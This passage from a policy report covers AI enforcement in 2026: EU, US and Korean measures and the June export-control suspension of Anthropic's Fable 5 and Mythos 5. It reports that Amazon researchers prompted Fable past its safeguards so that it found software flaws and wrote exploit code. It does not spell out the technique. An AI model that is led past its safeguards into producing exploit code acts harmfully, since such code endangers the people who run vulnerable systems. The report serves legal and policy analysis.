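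The $20,000 Korean fine is too small to influence a large developer by itself. A developer that fails to manage a powerful model's risks can be fined only if it also ignores the ministry's order to correct the problem. A public order from the government would probably worry a foreign company more than the fine.

Executive Order 14409 and the White House Accord carry no penalties, since both are voluntary.

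### Enforcement up to December 2026

The European Commission sent information requests to providers in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can ask for a model's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Receiving a request doesn't mean a provider is accused of breaking the law, but the Commission can fine a provider for a false or incomplete answer. No fine or recall appears to have followed.

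In the US, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The agency doesn't appear to have filed a complaint or announced a penalty, and there is no public sign that the inquiry concerns the 30-day retention rule.

California's law has been in force since January, and the state doesn't appear to have sued anyone under it. The New York and Illinois duties haven't begun. South Korea has promised not to fine anyone until at least 22 January 2027. Most of these authorities have had their powers for only a few months or don't have them yet, so the absence of penalties is weak evidence of whether developers are complying.

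### The June 2026 export-control directive

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreign nationals living in the US as well as those abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

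The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers found a way to prompt Fable past its safeguards so that it identified several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's case as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who compared the result to a working cyber weapon and claimed that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found only minor, already known flaws. It also complained that the letter gave no details of the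 security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

Anthropic later tested eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same exploit code. If that's right, attackers could still get the code elsewhere after Fable went offline. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in that result, and the government hasn't published a technical account to compare them with.

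Anthropic's statement also defended the retention rule, listing 30-day storage among its protections. Stored text lets the company study jailbreaks and stop successful ones. Retention did not prevent the government from forcing a shutdown.

### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security says Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

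The government didn't publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions in it. The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations, deals with military-intelligence uses in listed countries such as Russia and China. It fits badly with a ban on all foreign nationals, which would also cover civilians in countries such as Norway. The second, from the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

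Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the US counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An engineer who receives a model's weights has clearly received the technology. It is harder to say whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner prompts Fable, because the user receives only an answer and the weights stay on the provider's servers.

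An essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that this is probably not a release, because Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules and has written that potential access to technology doesn't count. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's skill by sending it many questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay counters that engineers can, with effort, work out a program's source code from the compiled version, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover giving the compiled version to a foreigner.

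Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its authority plausible. Some answers might themselves be controlled "technology", for instance if they explained how to use restricted attack software. That would justify blocking those answers. To justify cutting off every foreigner's access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was in dispute. He adds that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought the existing rules didn't cover it.

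The government therefore has a strong claim over the weights, but its claim over ordinary prompts looks weak. No court has decided the point. Legion LegalTech, an American company which had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the US government on 23 June. It claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the directive went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction. Commerce lifted the controls a week after the filing, and Legion dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

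### How the models disappeared from the clouds

The directive was addressed to Anthropic, which then had to get its resellers to act. According to AWS's status notice, copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), the cut-off happened because Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions. Data sharing stayed on for customers who had enabled it to use Fable on Bedrock, even though they could no longer use the model.

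GitHub suspended the model on the same day. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) claims that Microsoft Foundry also lost the model immediately and that running sessions began to fail. The site is little known, so the detail about sessions needs better confirmation. Google Cloud announced Fable 5 in its release notes on 9 June but did not list the suspension there, so a customer who relied on those notes would have had no warning.

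Companies could also be using Fable without realising it. The National Law Review advised them to check aliases, automatic upgrades and fallback rules for the model. A sales tool set to use "the latest Claude model" might have switched to Fable on Tuesday and stopped working on Friday.

### How long it lasted, and the terms of return

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models |
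| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence; Anthropic switches both models off |
| 26 June | Commerce allows Mythos 5 for listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services, with the clouds to follow |

Users were without Fable for 19 days, until 1 July. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) counts 18 days because it stops at 30 June, when Commerce lifted the controls. Anthropic gave no date for the model's return to cloud platforms, but a developer test shows it working on Bedrock on 1 July.

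The first relaxation was narrow. In the letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter calls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "the Covered Models". This third meaning of the phrase refers to the models under the licence requirement and is unrelated to Anthropic's retention terms or the executive order's classified threshold.

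According to Baran's summary of the letter of 30 June, Commerce can bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments or if circumstances change. Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. It also announced that it would give government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing.

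Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stops more of users' harmless coding and debugging requests. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, told customers of the reseller Vercel that the model hadn't changed and advised them to set up a fallback for blocked requests.

Anthropic also says the Commerce Department's own testing unit examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that's accurate, it's hard to see why Commerce needed to shut the model down for 18 days. When Mythos came back, Axios reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns.

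### Pressure outside the voluntary scheme

Executive Order 14409's voluntary scheme did not protect Anthropic from export controls, and neither did the company's pre-launch work with the government to test Fable's safeguards.

By the end of June, Anthropic had promised early access, information sharing and cooperation on releases. Much of this resembles what the executive order invites developers to do voluntarily. For Anthropic, some of it is now a condition of staying on the market, since Lutnick can reimpose the licence requirement if the company breaks these promises. Other developers haven't publicly signed anything similar, but they saw the requirement imposed on Anthropic.

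One case isn't enough to tell how the government treats developers in general, and this one may reflect its strained relationship with Anthropic more than a policy for all frontier models. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the directive. Rozenshtein cites reports that officials had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable cyber capabilities. The claim that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw comes from a former official, and there is no public record of the conversation.

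In its 12 June statement, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It complained that the process actually used had none of those qualities.

### Speed, certainty and appeal

| Lever | How fast | How predictable | Chance of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider suspends a customer | Minutes to days | Fairly, for obvious misuse; less so for security research | The provider, then a contract claim |
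| Provider withdraws ZDR | At any time (Anthropic) or after written notice (OpenAI) | Poorly, since it needs no proof of misuse | The provider, then a contract claim |
| State penalty | Probably months or years | The duties are public, but no case has tested them | A full defence in court before paying |
| EU fine or recall | Probably months or years | The same | A hearing, then the Court of Justice |
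| Korean fine | Not before late January 2027 | Needs an ignored order first | The Korean courts |
| Export-control letter | Hours | Hardly at all, since it needs no breach of a published duty | Weak |

The last measure is hard to appeal, for legal as well as practical reasons. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. A challenger can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those cases are harder to win. Ignoring the letter while a case proceeds is also unrealistic, because a wilful violation can bring a $1 million fine and up to 20 years in prison.

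If a model earns its developer $10 million a day, losing it for 19 days costs $190 million, while a single violation of California's law costs at most $1 million in penalties. The developer therefore has far more reason to fear the letter than the penalty. It can avoid the penalty by following the statute and its own framework, but there is no published rule on how to avoid the letter.
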